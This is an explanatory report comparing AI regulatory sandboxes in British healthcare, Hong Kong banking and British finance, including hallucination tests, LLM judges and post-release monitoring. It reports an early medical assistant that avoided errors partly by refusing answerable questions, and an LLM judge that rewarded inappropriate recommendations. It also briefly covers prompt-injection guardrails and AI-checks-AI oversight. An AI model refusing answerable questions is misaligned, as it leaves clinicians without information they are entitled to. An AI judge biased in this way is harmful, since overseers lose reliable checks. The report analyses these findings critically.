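SmartGuideline answers questions such as which drug to give or when to refer a patient. Its maker, AutoMedica, wanted to know whether retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) would stop an LLM from hallucinating. In RAG, the software searches a trusted database for relevant passages, and the LLM then writes an answer from them. AutoMedica's database held guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets standards for the health service. AutoMedica later added part of the national drug formulary.

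AutoMedica first defined the errors it would count. A hallucination was major if it could influence diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. An omission meant that the system gave no answer, or responded that the information was missing, when the information was available. AutoMedica expected no hallucinations from SmartGuideline and about 5% from ChatGPT-4o, the comparison system, and calculated that it needed at least 203 answers from each.

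It tested an early version, revised it and tested it again. In the study, each doctor received a random question drawn from the guidelines or the formulary and answered it with one of the two systems, without knowing which one. People then checked every answer by hand.

| System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, early version | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, first comparison | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
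| SmartGuideline, later version | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, second comparison | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early version avoided hallucinations partly by refusing to answer. Its strict safety rules made it handle slightly unusual wording poorly, and it had no drug data, although many of the questions were about drugs. Adding some of the formulary helped a lot. Even the later version gave no answer when a doctor asked for the "referral criteria" for a leg ulcer, although it could list the signs that a patient with one needs referral.

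The early omission rate may be too low. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* on hallucination, from a February 2025 workshop, reports the same 35 omissions in 333 SmartGuideline tests, or 10.5%. The early rate's denominator, 413, equals those 333 tests plus ChatGPT's 80 answers, so it may include both systems' answers by mistake.

AutoMedica also asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each. The answers were 94–97% alike on two measures of meaning, and most of the differences were in phrasing. This is encouraging, but two answers that differed only in the dose would also score as nearly identical.

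SmartGuideline's result of zero hallucinations in 436 answers doesn't rule out a true rate of 0.7%, or about one in 150. At that rate, a test of 436 answers would still find none about one time in twenty. The questions also came from the material in the database, so the test provides little evidence of how SmartGuideline performs when a doctor asks something the guidelines don't cover. The comparison with ChatGPT-4o, which had no such database, is good evidence that giving a model the right documents helps. But the company ran out of time to compare SmartGuideline with what doctors do now, which is often to look up the guideline themselves. Systems that use RAG can also still hallucinate. OncoFlow used it to match patients to treatments and reported a hallucination rate of 3.4%.

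ChatGPT's 5.3% hallucination rate depends on a broad definition of hallucination. AutoMedica classed 12 of the 23 hallucinations as correct information that the source did not support, eight as citing the wrong guideline and seven as factual errors, with some answers in more than one group. If only factual errors counted, the rate would be 1.6%.

AutoMedica gave omissions the lowest possible severity score, reasoning that a doctor who gets no answer has nothing wrong to act on. It then multiplied severity by likelihood, which gave SmartGuideline a risk score of 2 and ChatGPT a 9. Experts at the February workshop disagreed, arguing that missing information can be as harmful as false information, especially when the clinician doesn't know it is missing. Both views are reasonable because they concern different failures. A doctor will notice a blank answer, but an answer that recommends the right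 drug and omits the warning about which patients mustn't take it looks complete. The omission count included only blank answers and refusals.

The MHRA concluded that its guidance should encourage RAG, and that whenever companies adjust a model to reduce one kind of error, they should test for others, such as omissions.

### Letting one AI model grade another

Checking hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so several companies had an LLM do it. Philips tested this practice most directly. Its AutoImpression product writes the "impression", the short conclusion at the end of a radiology report. Philips had an LLM write 4,000 synthetic reports modelled on records from an American hospital, to see whether they could replace real ones in testing. A second LLM scored impressions from 0 to 10 on accuracy, clarity, completeness and groundedness (whether the report supports what the impression says).

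Two radiologists then reviewed the judge's scores for 70 impressions. They accepted 84% of its scores for clarity, 78% for groundedness, 75% for accuracy and 65% for completeness. The judge gave many 9s. It also gave higher scores to impressions that recommended a next step, even an inappropriate one such as surgery, which a radiologist wouldn't normally suggest.

The radiologists were also an unreliable benchmark. When they graded 20 pairs of real and synthetic reports, their scores showed no significant correlation, except for a negative one on the professionalism of the language in the real reports. The sample was very small, and Philips suspected that it had not trained the radiologists to use the scale in the same way.

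Octopath described a related problem at a workshop. Its software finds 32% more dividing cells in tissue slides than pathologists do, and molecular staining suggests that many of the extra ones are real. If so, a test that scores the software by its agreement with pathologists would count some correct findings as mistakes. (This is the company's own figure. The Airlock did not test the product.)

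Philips also planted errors in reports, such as swapping left and right, to test whether the judge would detect them. This was probably the most useful experiment, but the MHRA published no detection rate. The agency noted that the data were flawed because the LLM Philips used had been trained on the same hospital records. Nobody had time to assess whether AutoImpression's own conclusions were clinically correct, so the study provides some evidence about testing methods but almost none about the product's safety.

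### A shadow run on real consultations

The TORTUS test was the most live of the eleven. The software transcribes a consultation, and an LLM drafts a note or letter, which the clinician must review before it enters the patient's record. British clinicians already use the software. Its maker, TORTUS AI, certified it as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, which requires no outside assessment. That class fits software that documents what happened. But if a draft contains a diagnosis that nobody made, the software has arguably started to influence care. The company wanted to know how often this happens.

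TORTUS has two safety mechanisms. The Shell compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites whatever the transcript doesn't support. The Context Guardrail screens any extra text the clinician types, to block instructions such as a request for a likely diagnosis.

The company first tested both mechanisms on simulated consultations, each with a problematic instruction added. It then passed real consultations through the system with each mechanism on or off, while clinicians kept using the normal version. An LLM judge decided whether each passage that the transcript didn't support could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. The company calls such content "drift", but "out-of-scope content" is clearer because nothing has to change over time. The table gives the share of notes with at least one such passage.

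| Mechanisms switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both the simulations and real consultations. The Context Guardrail reduced out-of-scope content in the simulations, which tested it against attempts to manipulate the software. It had no statistically significant effect on real consultations, because real users rarely make such attempts.

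The simulated consultations also made the system look more accurate than it was. With both mechanisms on, about 0.2% of passages in the simulated notes were unsupported by the transcript, compared with 1.1% in the real ones, roughly five times the rate. The simulated consultations came mostly from public datasets, which are heavily weighted towards infections and lack the interruptions, background noise and overlapping speech of a real clinic.

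A rate of 98.9% supported passages is compatible with the finding that one real note in five had a problem, because a note has many passages. If a note has 20 passages and each has a 1.1% chance of being unsupported, about 20% of notes will contain at least one unsupported passage. TORTUS AI collected data on 53,681 consultations in a single week. At that volume, a rate of one in five would mean more than 10,000 flagged drafts a week for clinicians to correct.

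However, the flags are probably too broad to show that the software was straying into diagnosis. With both mechanisms off, 3.0% of passages in real notes weren't supported by the transcript, and the judge flagged 2.9% of passages as able to affect clinical decisions. The two samples differ, but the two rates nearly match in every condition, simulated or real, so the judge seems to have flagged almost anything unsupported. For example, one note said the clinician had told the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, when the clinician hadn't. That error could have legal consequences, but it isn't a diagnosis. In the simulated notes with both mechanisms on, the judge linked only 0.3% to a diagnosis and 1% to a prescription. It put 12% in the "other" category, which can't be right if only 10% of notes had any flag.

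TORTUS AI had hoped the workshop would produce a checklist for clinicians to apply to the notes, but it didn't. Nobody looked at the real consultations, because the company designed the shadow run to avoid storing or seeing patients' data. This protects privacy, but it means that an LLM's assessment is the only evidence on the notes from those consultations.

The study also did not measure two kinds of error. The company reported only whether the source supported what was in the note, so a note that omitted a patient's allergy could get a perfect score. If the software misheard a drug name, the name would be wrong in both the transcript and the note, so it would count as supported.

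All these errors were in drafts, and the study did not measure how many of them clinicians catch. Workshop participants expected people to check less carefully as they came to trust the product, and suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each note and how much of it they change. Some members of the Airlock's expert committee wanted fewer than one error in 100 from automated transcription. Clinicians replied that they couldn't guarantee better than 99% accuracy in their own transcription.

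### What clinicians want explained

OncoFlow prepares cases for the meetings where specialists decide how to treat a cancer patient. One part extracts facts from medical reports and another matches them to treatment guidelines. The company wanted to find out whether simpler software would be easier to explain and whether an LLM would be more accurate.

The test used 9,000 pathology and 3,000 radiology reports on breast cancer patients from Barts Health, a London hospital group, which removed the patients' identities. Software that followed fixed rules could extract dates and numbers but did poorly on all harder tasks. The best LLM setup extracted facts with up to 90% accuracy. In the matching task, the best setup found the right general guidelines 92% of the time and the right drug protocols every time. The rule-based software was the clearer option, but it performed so badly that the company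 learned little about the trade-off between clarity and accuracy.

OncoFlow then asked 16 clinicians what they wanted from an explanation. Twelve called it extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six wanted step-by-step reasoning, and three were happy with a brief summary. Only one would accept a recommendation with no reasons. All 16 wanted to know when the system was uncertain.

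The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* on explainability reports that participants in a March 2025 workshop thought regulators need to understand a model's overall behaviour, while clinicians need to know why it gave a particular answer for a particular patient. They warned that too much detail can lower people's confidence and too little can lead to blind trust. Some explanation methods merely give people something else to interpret. The document also calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be understandable. OncoFlow's results suggest otherwise, but one product is not enough to settle the question.

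The survey and the workshop collected opinions but did not measure whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong recommendations, which matters more for safety than whether clinicians like them. An explanation could even reduce safety if a plausible list of reasons persuades a busy doctor to accept a wrong recommendation.

### Drift and monitoring after release

FAMOS, from the company Newton's Tree, is a dashboard for detecting drift in other companies' AI products, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. It tracks changes in the incoming images and the AI's outputs, and how often clinicians agree with the AI.

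Newton's Tree tried a dashboard with chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. The trial was planned for nearly 3,000 patients, but the MHRA's account mentions only 180 reviewed reports and was published before the analysis was finished. The dashboard showed data with little delay. It also showed that Glasgow's images had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, as those from Leeds, and that they fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals.

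Readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same. The Glasgow readers were four trainees who worked irregular hours, including nights. The Leeds readers were three radiographers, each with over ten years' experience, and one trainee, all working office hours. Newton's Tree suggested that the Glasgow readers might be prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it.

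The MHRA's summary goes further and states that the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance", but the evidence doesn't support that much confidence. With four readers per hospital, one person could have produced the trend. Agreement also rises when readers learn that the AI is usually right. To distinguish this from over-reliance, Newton's Tree would need to know how often readers accepted wrong answers from the AI, which the interim results don't include. The ambiguity matters for Utah, where a high agreement rate is a reason to reduce human review, whereas the company in Glasgow treated rising agreement as a warning sign.

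Nobody in the Airlock has worked out how large a change should trigger action. Octopath told a workshop that its software's sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week, which the company attributed to changes in the patients. The diseases Eye2Gene covers are so rare, and genetic tests so often inconclusive, that it may take years to learn whether the software was right. DeepX AI pointed out that a good overall score can hide poor results on skin tones that are rare in British data.

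Workshop participants worried even more about what happens after a warning. It was often unclear who should act on it, and manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other didn't engage. Some feared that if clinicians reported every disagreement with an AI system, they would overwhelm the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff tell the MHRA about problems with medicines and devices.

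### Changing a product after approval

Monitoring is of little use if a company must restart the approval process to fix the problems it finds. Much of phase 2 therefore dealt with predetermined change control plans, in which a company and the organisation that assesses its device agree in advance which changes the company may make and what evidence each one needs.

NHS England's detailed plan for Safe Summarisation covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring. A change cannot go ahead if the new version fails checks on measures such as hallucination and completeness. The team also used LLM judges, but the MHRA concluded from the team's work that they are not enough on their own.

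Panakeia examined when an improvement is big enough to need a new assessment. It compared two versions of PANProfiler and found that the second performed better, with no change in its purpose or risk class. The company argued that current rules can handle such an update but don't make clear how to classify it.

DeepX AI asked whether a plan could allow a company to reduce clinicians' checks in stages, which is essentially Utah's model. The workshop only discussed the idea. In the MHRA's analysis, removing a clinician's confirmation might change a device's risk, and even its legal class, even if the software stayed the same. On that view, moving from one of Utah's phases to the next would be a change to the product and would need its own evidence.

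A product can also gradually become a medical device in law as its developer adds features. Numan's chatbot, Nu, gives weight-loss patients general advice on diet and habits, and the company does not regard it as a medical device. Workshop participants gave weight to disclaimers and wording when they discussed such products in the abstract, but they judged concrete scenarios by what the product did. Advice about walking more seemed fine to them, but explaining a patient's own blood results seemed medical.

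### What the evaluators found and what has changed

The University of Nottingham evaluated the pilot through observation and 29 interview sessions with 25 people. Participants found it open and collaborative, and several companies said it had pushed them to do safety work they would otherwise have put off. They also felt the short schedule had kept the tests shallow. The research agency Woodnewton evaluated phase 2 and reported similar views. Companies were involved for about six months, but the Airlock's technical experts thought testing alone needed six to twelve. Some participants found the workshops too theoretical or dominated by people who knew the regulations. Both evaluators assessed how well the programme ran and did not check the companies' results.

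The schedule also slipped. Work on the phase 2 test plans continued into January 2026, and the three companies that did more than attend a workshop finished their analysis in April and May, after the official end in March. Access to data limited what several companies could study. OncoFlow chose breast cancer partly because it could get the data, and DeepX AI had to ask whether foreign or synthetic images could make up for gaps in British ones.

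Participants' most consistent request in phase 2 was for the MHRA to turn its findings into clear guidance, but little has appeared so far. The pilot produced 40 recommendations and phase 2 another 31, many of them for guidance that the MHRA or others should write. The agency also passes its findings to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission started work in September 2025 to advise on a new framework, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). The Commission's recommendations were still to come when the MHRA updated its phase 2 report in July 2026.

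The most concrete legal change is in draft regulations that appeared while the MHRA was writing up phase 2. They would formally recognise change control plans in UK law, though the MHRA does not say that the Airlock prompted them. They would apply only to devices that need outside assessment. That excludes TORTUS in its present class, and PANProfiler because it counts as a general diagnostic test.

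The health department is funding a third phase for three years from April 2026. In the call for applicants on its *AI Airlock* page, the MHRA asks for products that raise questions about monitoring after release and oversight throughout a device's life. The MHRA and NICE have also set up a separate Airlock for AI in mental health.

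## Hong Kong: generative AI in banks

Banks in Hong Kong have tried generative AI (AI that produces text, images or video) on jobs such as drafting reports on suspected money laundering and answering customers' questions. The trials took place in a sandbox that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, set up with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. Like Britain's AI Airlock, the sandbox mostly kept its products away from the public. Nearly all the trials that the HKMA has described used public, recorded or synthetic data, the second-lowest of the six degrees. The published results contain much practical advice on building these systems but very few error rates.

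### Who took part, and on what data

The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*, published on 31 October 2025, covers the first cohort's 15 use cases from ten banks. The regulator picked them from more than 40 proposals. The banks included HSBC, Standard Chartered and Livi, an online bank. Four technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, worked with them. Trials began in early 2025, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (Chu, 2025), a letter to every bank in the city.

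The banks ran their models at Cyberport's AI Supercomputing Centre. The HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"* (2025) explains that computing time was free and supervisors gave feedback. The regulator chose proposals for their novelty, complexity, value to the industry and fair use of the shared computers. Risk to customers was not a criterion, and there was little need for it because so few customers were involved.

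Some banks used text from their own public websites. Others used internal records, after masking names and identity numbers or replacing account numbers with random codes. Several generated synthetic data. Hang Seng Bank tried to automate part of its fraud investigations using only synthetic cases with no real personal details, according to the Hong Kong finance site now財經's article *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*. More than 90% of the data its system extracted matched the reference answers.

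In the trial closest to public use, the bank showed AI-generated market commentary videos, before launch, to customers who had volunteered for a feedback panel and asked how smooth and natural the videos seemed. In other trials, staff posed as customers, and compliance experts reviewed cases that a model had marked as uncertain. The HKMA describes no trial in which a customer's loan or payment depended on the AI's output, and no shadow run on live cases.

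### The efficiency figures

The results that attracted the most attention were about time.

| What the banks measured | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare suspicious-transaction reports and case narratives | 30–80% less | Not stated, presumably the usual process |
| Time to process a memo | About five minutes | One day |
| Time to produce "high-quality outputs" | 60% less | Manual methods |
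| Share of case narratives analysed | 100% | Samples covering a fraction of cases |
| Outputs that users rated favourably | 86% | Nothing |
| Credit assessments that users rated a valuable reference | Over 70% | Nothing |

The HKMA passed on these figures from the banks without saying which bank each came from or how many cases it covered. The units are also uncertain, because The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described the 60% as time saved on risk assessment reports and the 86% as a share of users rather than outputs.

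It is also unclear whether the times include checking the AI's work. Suppose an investigator needs four hours to prepare a report. A 30% reduction saves 72 minutes, but if the investigator spends 40 minutes checking the AI's draft, the net saving is 32 minutes. Similarly, the memo figure of "one day" could mean a day of work, or an hour of work on a document that sat in a queue until the afternoon. The savings may well be real, but the figures are too unclear for a bank to use in planning its staffing.

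### Preparing the data

The banks found that preparing data could take longer than training the model. For one bank's customer chatbot, staff copied product details and frequently asked questions from the bank's website by hand and turned them into question-and-answer pairs in English. A small model trained on these as an experiment performed unevenly across languages, so staff translated the pairs into Traditional and Simplified Chinese to give each language equal weight. They then tested the model with new questions, noted the subjects it handled badly and wrote more pairs about them. Finally, they split compound questions into simple ones and had a language model suggest other ways of asking each, which human experts checked.

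This is careful work, but all the questions came from the bank or from a model. Customers in Hong Kong often mix Cantonese and English in one message, or ask about "the card" when they have three. Questions based on website text probably don't show how well a chatbot handles such messages.

Other banks had narrower problems. One had so few training examples that its model overfitted, meaning it learned those examples too closely and hallucinated on new ones. The bank responded by adding artificial variations of its transaction records. Another bank found that its own product names confused the model, so it trained the model to write a placeholder, which ordinary software could replace with the right name from a database. This is one of the better ideas in the HKMA's report because the model can no longer get the name wrong.

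### Retrieval or fine-tuning

A bank can teach a model about its business in two main ways. One is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which AutoMedica used for medical guidelines in Britain. The other is fine-tuning, in which the bank trains the model further on its own examples.

RAG kept answers up to date and let chatbots cite the paragraph they had used, but the search made them slower. Fine-tuned models responded quickly and handled banking language well, but they had only the information in their training data and could make up answers to other questions. The HKMA recommends combining the two, with a fine-tuned model using passages found by a search. It gives no accuracy figures for RAG alone, fine-tuning alone or the two together, so other banks don't learn how large the trade-offs are.

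The figures it does give are mostly about cost. Several banks used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. At one bank, this method reduced accuracy by less than 3% compared with full fine-tuning and needed much less hardware.

Another bank fine-tuned a small model to find investment opportunities in financial news, training it on step-by-step reasoning written by a much larger model. An LLM then compared successive versions on 500 articles, and rated the third version above the second about 70% of the time, both for its logic and for the range of industries it linked to the news. The bank also scored each version on how often it agreed with a large model's analysis. These tests show that a small model can imitate a large one at low cost. The HKMA mentions no check on whether the opportunities would have made money, so a small model could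 have scored well by copying a large model's mistakes.

### A suspicious-transaction report, from input to filing

In the best-documented case, a bank had a model draft suspicious-transaction reports, which banks must file when they suspect money laundering. The bank used Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba, and worked in three rounds.

In the first round, the unmodified model produced drafts that had some of the right structure but were too poor to score. In the second, the bank gave it better instructions and a few sample reports. The tone and terminology improved, but the drafts scored below 0.02 on both BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a text's words and phrases match those of a human-written one. A perfect match scores 1. For the third round, the bank fine-tuned the model on 1,000 narratives annotated with the flow of funds, the customer's behaviour and the risks.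 Both scores rose above 0.86, which the HKMA calls "excellent performance".

A score of 0.86 can leave a serious error undetected. In an invented example, a bank gives the model a customer's March transactions, with her name and account number masked. An investigator would write, "Between 3 and 7 March the customer received HK$480,000 in twelve transfers from unrelated individuals and sent HK$475,000 overseas within hours." The model writes the same sentence but drops a zero from the amount received, making it HK$48,000.

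Twenty of the 21 words still match, so the draft scores 0.95 on the simplest version of ROUGE. BLEU also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. Here 18 of 20 pairs, 16 of 19 triples and 14 of 18 runs of four match. The standard formula multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root, which gives (20/21 × 18/20 × 16/19 × 14/18)^¼ ≈ 0.87. The draft exceeds the HKMA's threshold for excellence even though its main sum is wrong by a factor of ten.

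A simple check outside the model would catch this mistake. Software would add up the twelve incoming transfers, find HK$480,000 and flag the mismatch. The investigator would then correct the figure, compare the rest of the draft with the account and decide whether to file. Another bank in the sandbox made such checks easier by using its model only to extract facts from fraud alerts. A separate step wrote the report, so a reviewer could check a short list of facts before reading any prose.

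The bank's lowest and highest scores are also odd. Two English reports on similar subjects normally share far more than 2% of their words, so the second-round drafts may have been in a different language or format from the human ones, or the scoring may have had a fault. Two investigators who wrote up the same case separately would rarely reach 0.86, so the reports probably follow a template. The HKMA doesn't say how many drafts the bank scored, but it would be about 100 if the bank held back a tenth of 1,000 samples for the final test, as was common in the sandbox. The HKMA also doesn't say how many drafts contained a wrong fact, which would be the most useful number for an investigator.

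### Reducing hallucinations, and what it costs

Banks checked for hallucinations mainly by comparing an answer with the document it should have come from. Some made this easier by having the model list the sentences that supported its answer, or quote the title of its source. To prevent hallucinations, they told chatbots to use only the text supplied and to apologise if it didn't contain the answer. They also had models fill in a fixed form that included a confidence field, and give an answer only if confidence was high.

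One bank reduced the randomness in its model's choice of words. A language model writes by choosing each next word from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The bank set the "temperature" to between 0.1 and 0.3, which makes unlikely words even rarer, and restricted the choice to the 10 to 30 most likely candidates. Low randomness makes answers more consistent, including wrong ones. If the contract sets the penalty for closing a deposit early at 60 days' interest, but the model gives the highest probability to 30, it will tell almost every customer 30.

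The banks accepted that instructions alone were not enough, partly because small changes in wording could change the output a lot. But the HKMA does not publish a hallucination rate from before or after any of these measures. AutoMedica's test in Britain was small, but its results included counts.

The drawbacks of the guardrails are just as hard to judge. A chatbot instructed to apologise when unsure will turn away some customers it could have helped, as AutoMedica's early version did. The HKMA gives no refusal rate for any bank. It says that RAG adds delay but not how much. Its one clear figure on speed is that a version of the model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took about half as long as one with 32 billion and achieved about 80% of its performance. That may be a poor trade-off. If "performance" meant the share of correct answers and the larger model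 got 95% right, the smaller one would get 76% right, and wrong answers would rise from 5 in 100 to 24 in 100.

Guardrails can also introduce errors. To prevent bias, the HKMA suggests software that rewrites customers' questions before they reach the model. In its example, a question about whether a product suits an elderly retiree becomes one about a person with low risk tolerance and a fixed income. Both details are assumptions based on age, which the rewrite is supposed to prevent, and a wealthy 70-year-old who likes risk would get advice meant for someone else.

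A more convincing safeguard came from a bank whose model judged whether a news item or record concerned a particular customer. The model could answer "relevant", "irrelevant" or "not sure", but its "not sure" answers were often wrong because it had been given few ambiguous examples. The bank began sending cases above a set level of uncertainty to compliance experts and used their decisions to improve the model. The HKMA does not report how many cases reach the experts or how many wrong answers the model gives confidently, and how well the safeguard works depends on both.

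### What a report that promotes adoption leaves out

The HKMA discusses hallucination, bias, leaks of private data and prompt injection, in which someone words a message to override the model's instructions. For most of these risks, it lists defences but gives no results. One bank tested its chatbot for bias with pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as the customer's gender, and assessed more than 500 answers. The HKMA explains the method over two pages but does not say whether the chatbot was biased.

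The HKMA doesn't report how much money laundering the models missed, how often staff approved a bad draft, or what customers did after a wrong answer. The banks could have measured missed money laundering by testing the models on old cases, but the trials could not have measured customers' responses without real customers. The HKMA also doesn't describe any of the 15 use cases as a failure, though it would be unusual for that many experimental uses of software all to succeed.

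The programme's purpose probably explains much of this. When it launched the sandbox, the HKMA (2024) said it would share good practices in AI "to encourage adoption". In *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium*, Carmen Chu (2025), its head of banking supervision, told participants they had gathered to "celebrate the successful completion" of the first cohort. The report itself concludes that generative AI is a "strategic imperative" for banks.

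The report describes problems that were solved, including the score of 0.02, the confusing product names and the unreliable "not sure" answers, and gives a fix for each. Unsolved problems are harder to publish, because a bank would be admitting them to its own supervisor, and the supervisor would be publicising a weakness in its own programme. So the report is a useful manual for engineers, but if it doesn't mention a failure, that is little evidence that the failure didn't occur. The HKMA's staff may know more than they published. Nine of the ten banks also produced their own fact sheets or reports, which the HKMA links to while noting that they don't necessarily represent its views.

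### AI that checks AI

The second cohort was larger, with 27 use cases from 20 banks and 14 technology partners, chosen from more than 60 proposals. Its theme was "A.I. vs. A.I." (HKMA, 2025), which covers using one model to check the quality of another's output and using AI to simulate attacks on banks, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of people), to test their defences. The HKMA had also organised workshops to match banks with technology firms, including one on deepfakes (HKMA, 2025).

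The first cohort had already used LLMs as judges to score outputs during testing, as Philips did in Britain. Hang Seng is going further in a successor programme, where its "AI judge" will review each chatbot reply before the customer sees it, according to now財經. The model will do the checking that a human would do under prior review.

Suppose the chatbot writes 1,000 replies and 50 are wrong. A judge that catches 80% of the errors lets ten through. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the correct replies, it holds back about 29 of them. That would be a clear improvement for most banks, but catching 80% of the errors depends on the two models making different mistakes. If the chatbot quotes last year's fee from an old leaflet, a judge that checks the reply against the same leaflet will approve it. Two models with similar training may also make the same mistakes.

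A bank can measure how many errors its judge misses only if people regularly grade a random sample of the replies the judge approved. Reviewing only the rejected replies would reveal false alarms but no missed errors. The HKMA's first report says that humans should keep oversight of "critical decisions", but does not state how many errors any bank's judge caught.

### Results from 2026

Technical testing for the second cohort had finished by 15 October 2026, and the HKMA called the results positive, according to a Chinese news report, *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* (卢, 2026). More than 60% of the use cases explored AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps within limits the bank sets.

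Ping An Digital Bank published one of the few figures. It tested software that checks customers' selfies for signs of forgery, and claimed an accuracy of over 96% in a press release, *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). The release doesn't give the number of fake images in the test, which makes a big difference. If 10 of 10,000 applicants used a deepfake, and the software was right 96% of the time on both real and fake faces, it would catch nine or ten of the fakes but also flag about 400 honest customers. Only about one alarm in 40 would be real. Someone would have to deal with the other 39, and a test on equal numbers of real and fake images would give little indication of that workload.

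HSBC completed two trials, one on translating text into sign language and one on detecting deepfake photographs and altered identity documents. It gave no error rates in its statement to now財經 (*滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例*). It said the sandbox lets it test and improve products before it considers using them widely.

The regulators for securities, insurance and pensions have joined the HKMA in a wider programme, GenA.I. Sandbox++. Its first cohort, announced on 27 August 2026, has 36 use cases from 30 financial institutions (HKMA, *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*). The pensions regulator's examples include "agentic payment" and a team of AI agents that looks for fraud (MPFA, 2026). Although the products are becoming more autonomous, the tests are not necessarily getting closer to live use. Hang Seng's two trials in the programme will use public or synthetic data in a controlled environment,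 and a human will make the final decision when the AI helps to vet a new business customer.

The HKMA has also begun to set out what it expects of banks outside the sandbox. Cheng (2026) reported in *Know your agent* that the HKMA issued a framework on accountability, resilience and trust in October, and that by November it had started Project SAGE, which explores safeguards for financial transactions that AI carries out by itself. Earlier in the year, its head of enforcement said the regulator would never accept a bank blaming a machine for a failure in its controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). Lai (2026) found in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry has welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, but that smaller banks may struggle to govern their models.

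The HKMA is working with the Bank for International Settlements, Britain's FCA and the Saudi central bank on a toolkit that may help banks judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable. The partners planned to test a prototype in the last quarter of 2026 and hoped to release the toolkit early in 2027, according to 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026).

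## Britain's financial regulator: AI Live Testing

Britain's FCA designed AI Live Testing for systems that are about to deal with real customers, whereas Hong Kong's banks mostly tested AI on stored or artificial data. Fourteen companies have joined since October 2025, including NatWest, Barclays and UBS. The FCA's evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the public can learn a good deal about how the tests work and what companies expected to go wrong, but very little about how the AI has performed.

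### Who can join, and on what terms

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* sets out the entry conditions. A firm needs a mature proof of concept, meaning a working prototype that it plans to launch within a few months. It must already have done some testing, identified the risks specific to its system, and worked out how to test for them in live use. The AI must also matter to financial customers or markets, so an HR tool may not qualify. Firms still experimenting can use a separate programme, the Supercharged Sandbox, which offers computing power and synthetic data.

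Participants get expert help but no general waiver of the rules. The FCA expects them to hold whatever authorisation their business requires. It may give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a particular requirement, where it thinks this appropriate. Doctronic needed much more than this from Utah, but the difficulty for British financial firms is working out how existing rules apply to AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) explains that the FCA has long said it won't write AI-specific rules. Many firms therefore probably need help interpreting the existing rules more than an exemption from them.

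The FCA can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time, but this may not stop the firm from using its AI. A bank that never needed a waiver could presumably keep using its system after leaving AI Live Testing, unless the FCA stopped it with its ordinary powers. By contrast, if Utah ends its agreement with Doctronic, the company loses the legal protection that lets its AI renew prescriptions.

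### Testing more than the model

Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, writes in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA looks at the whole "AI system" rather than only at foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. He includes in this the model, the setting in which the firm uses it, the risks in that setting, the firm's governance and human oversight, its evaluation methods, and its controls on the model's inputs and outputs. He argues that nobody can understand the risks of an AI product apart from its particular use.

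Testing a language model on its own seems insufficient. Two banks could license the same model to help customers who have fallen behind on their loans. One could use it to draft replies for a trained adviser, while the other lets it agree repayment plans directly with customers. A test of the model alone would give both banks the same score despite this difference.

The FCA brought in Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI, as its technical partner. Advai's staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements and see everything participants send the regulator. Advai (2025) describes its job as finding out how firms test AI now and where they struggle, and helping to define good practice. Because it sells AI testing, Advai has a commercial interest in how much testing the FCA comes to expect. It also responded to the FCA's 2025 consultation on the programme.

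### The three phases

The first group covered debt resolution, among other subjects. For example, a hypothetical bank might want an AI assistant to agree repayment plans with customers who have missed loan payments.

In the *discovery* phase, the bank, FCA specialists and Advai discuss the assistant's purpose, who is accountable for it, how it works, which suppliers it depends on and how it could harm people. They might realise that a customer who is ashamed of a gambling debt will not mention it, and that the assistant will then propose payments the customer can't afford. The bank and the FCA also have to agree on safeguards, including a way to deal with any harm.

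In *framework validation*, reviewers check the bank's proposals for testing and monitoring, mainly for how well they address the risks from the discovery phase. The reviewers should object if the bank proposes to count only how many customers accept a plan, because someone desperate to end the conversation may accept anything. The share of plans that fail within three months would be a better measure.

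During *system testing*, the bank uses the assistant with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The bank runs this test itself, and the participants then evaluate the findings together. The FCA "may ask" for monitoring information, whereas Utah requires data every month.

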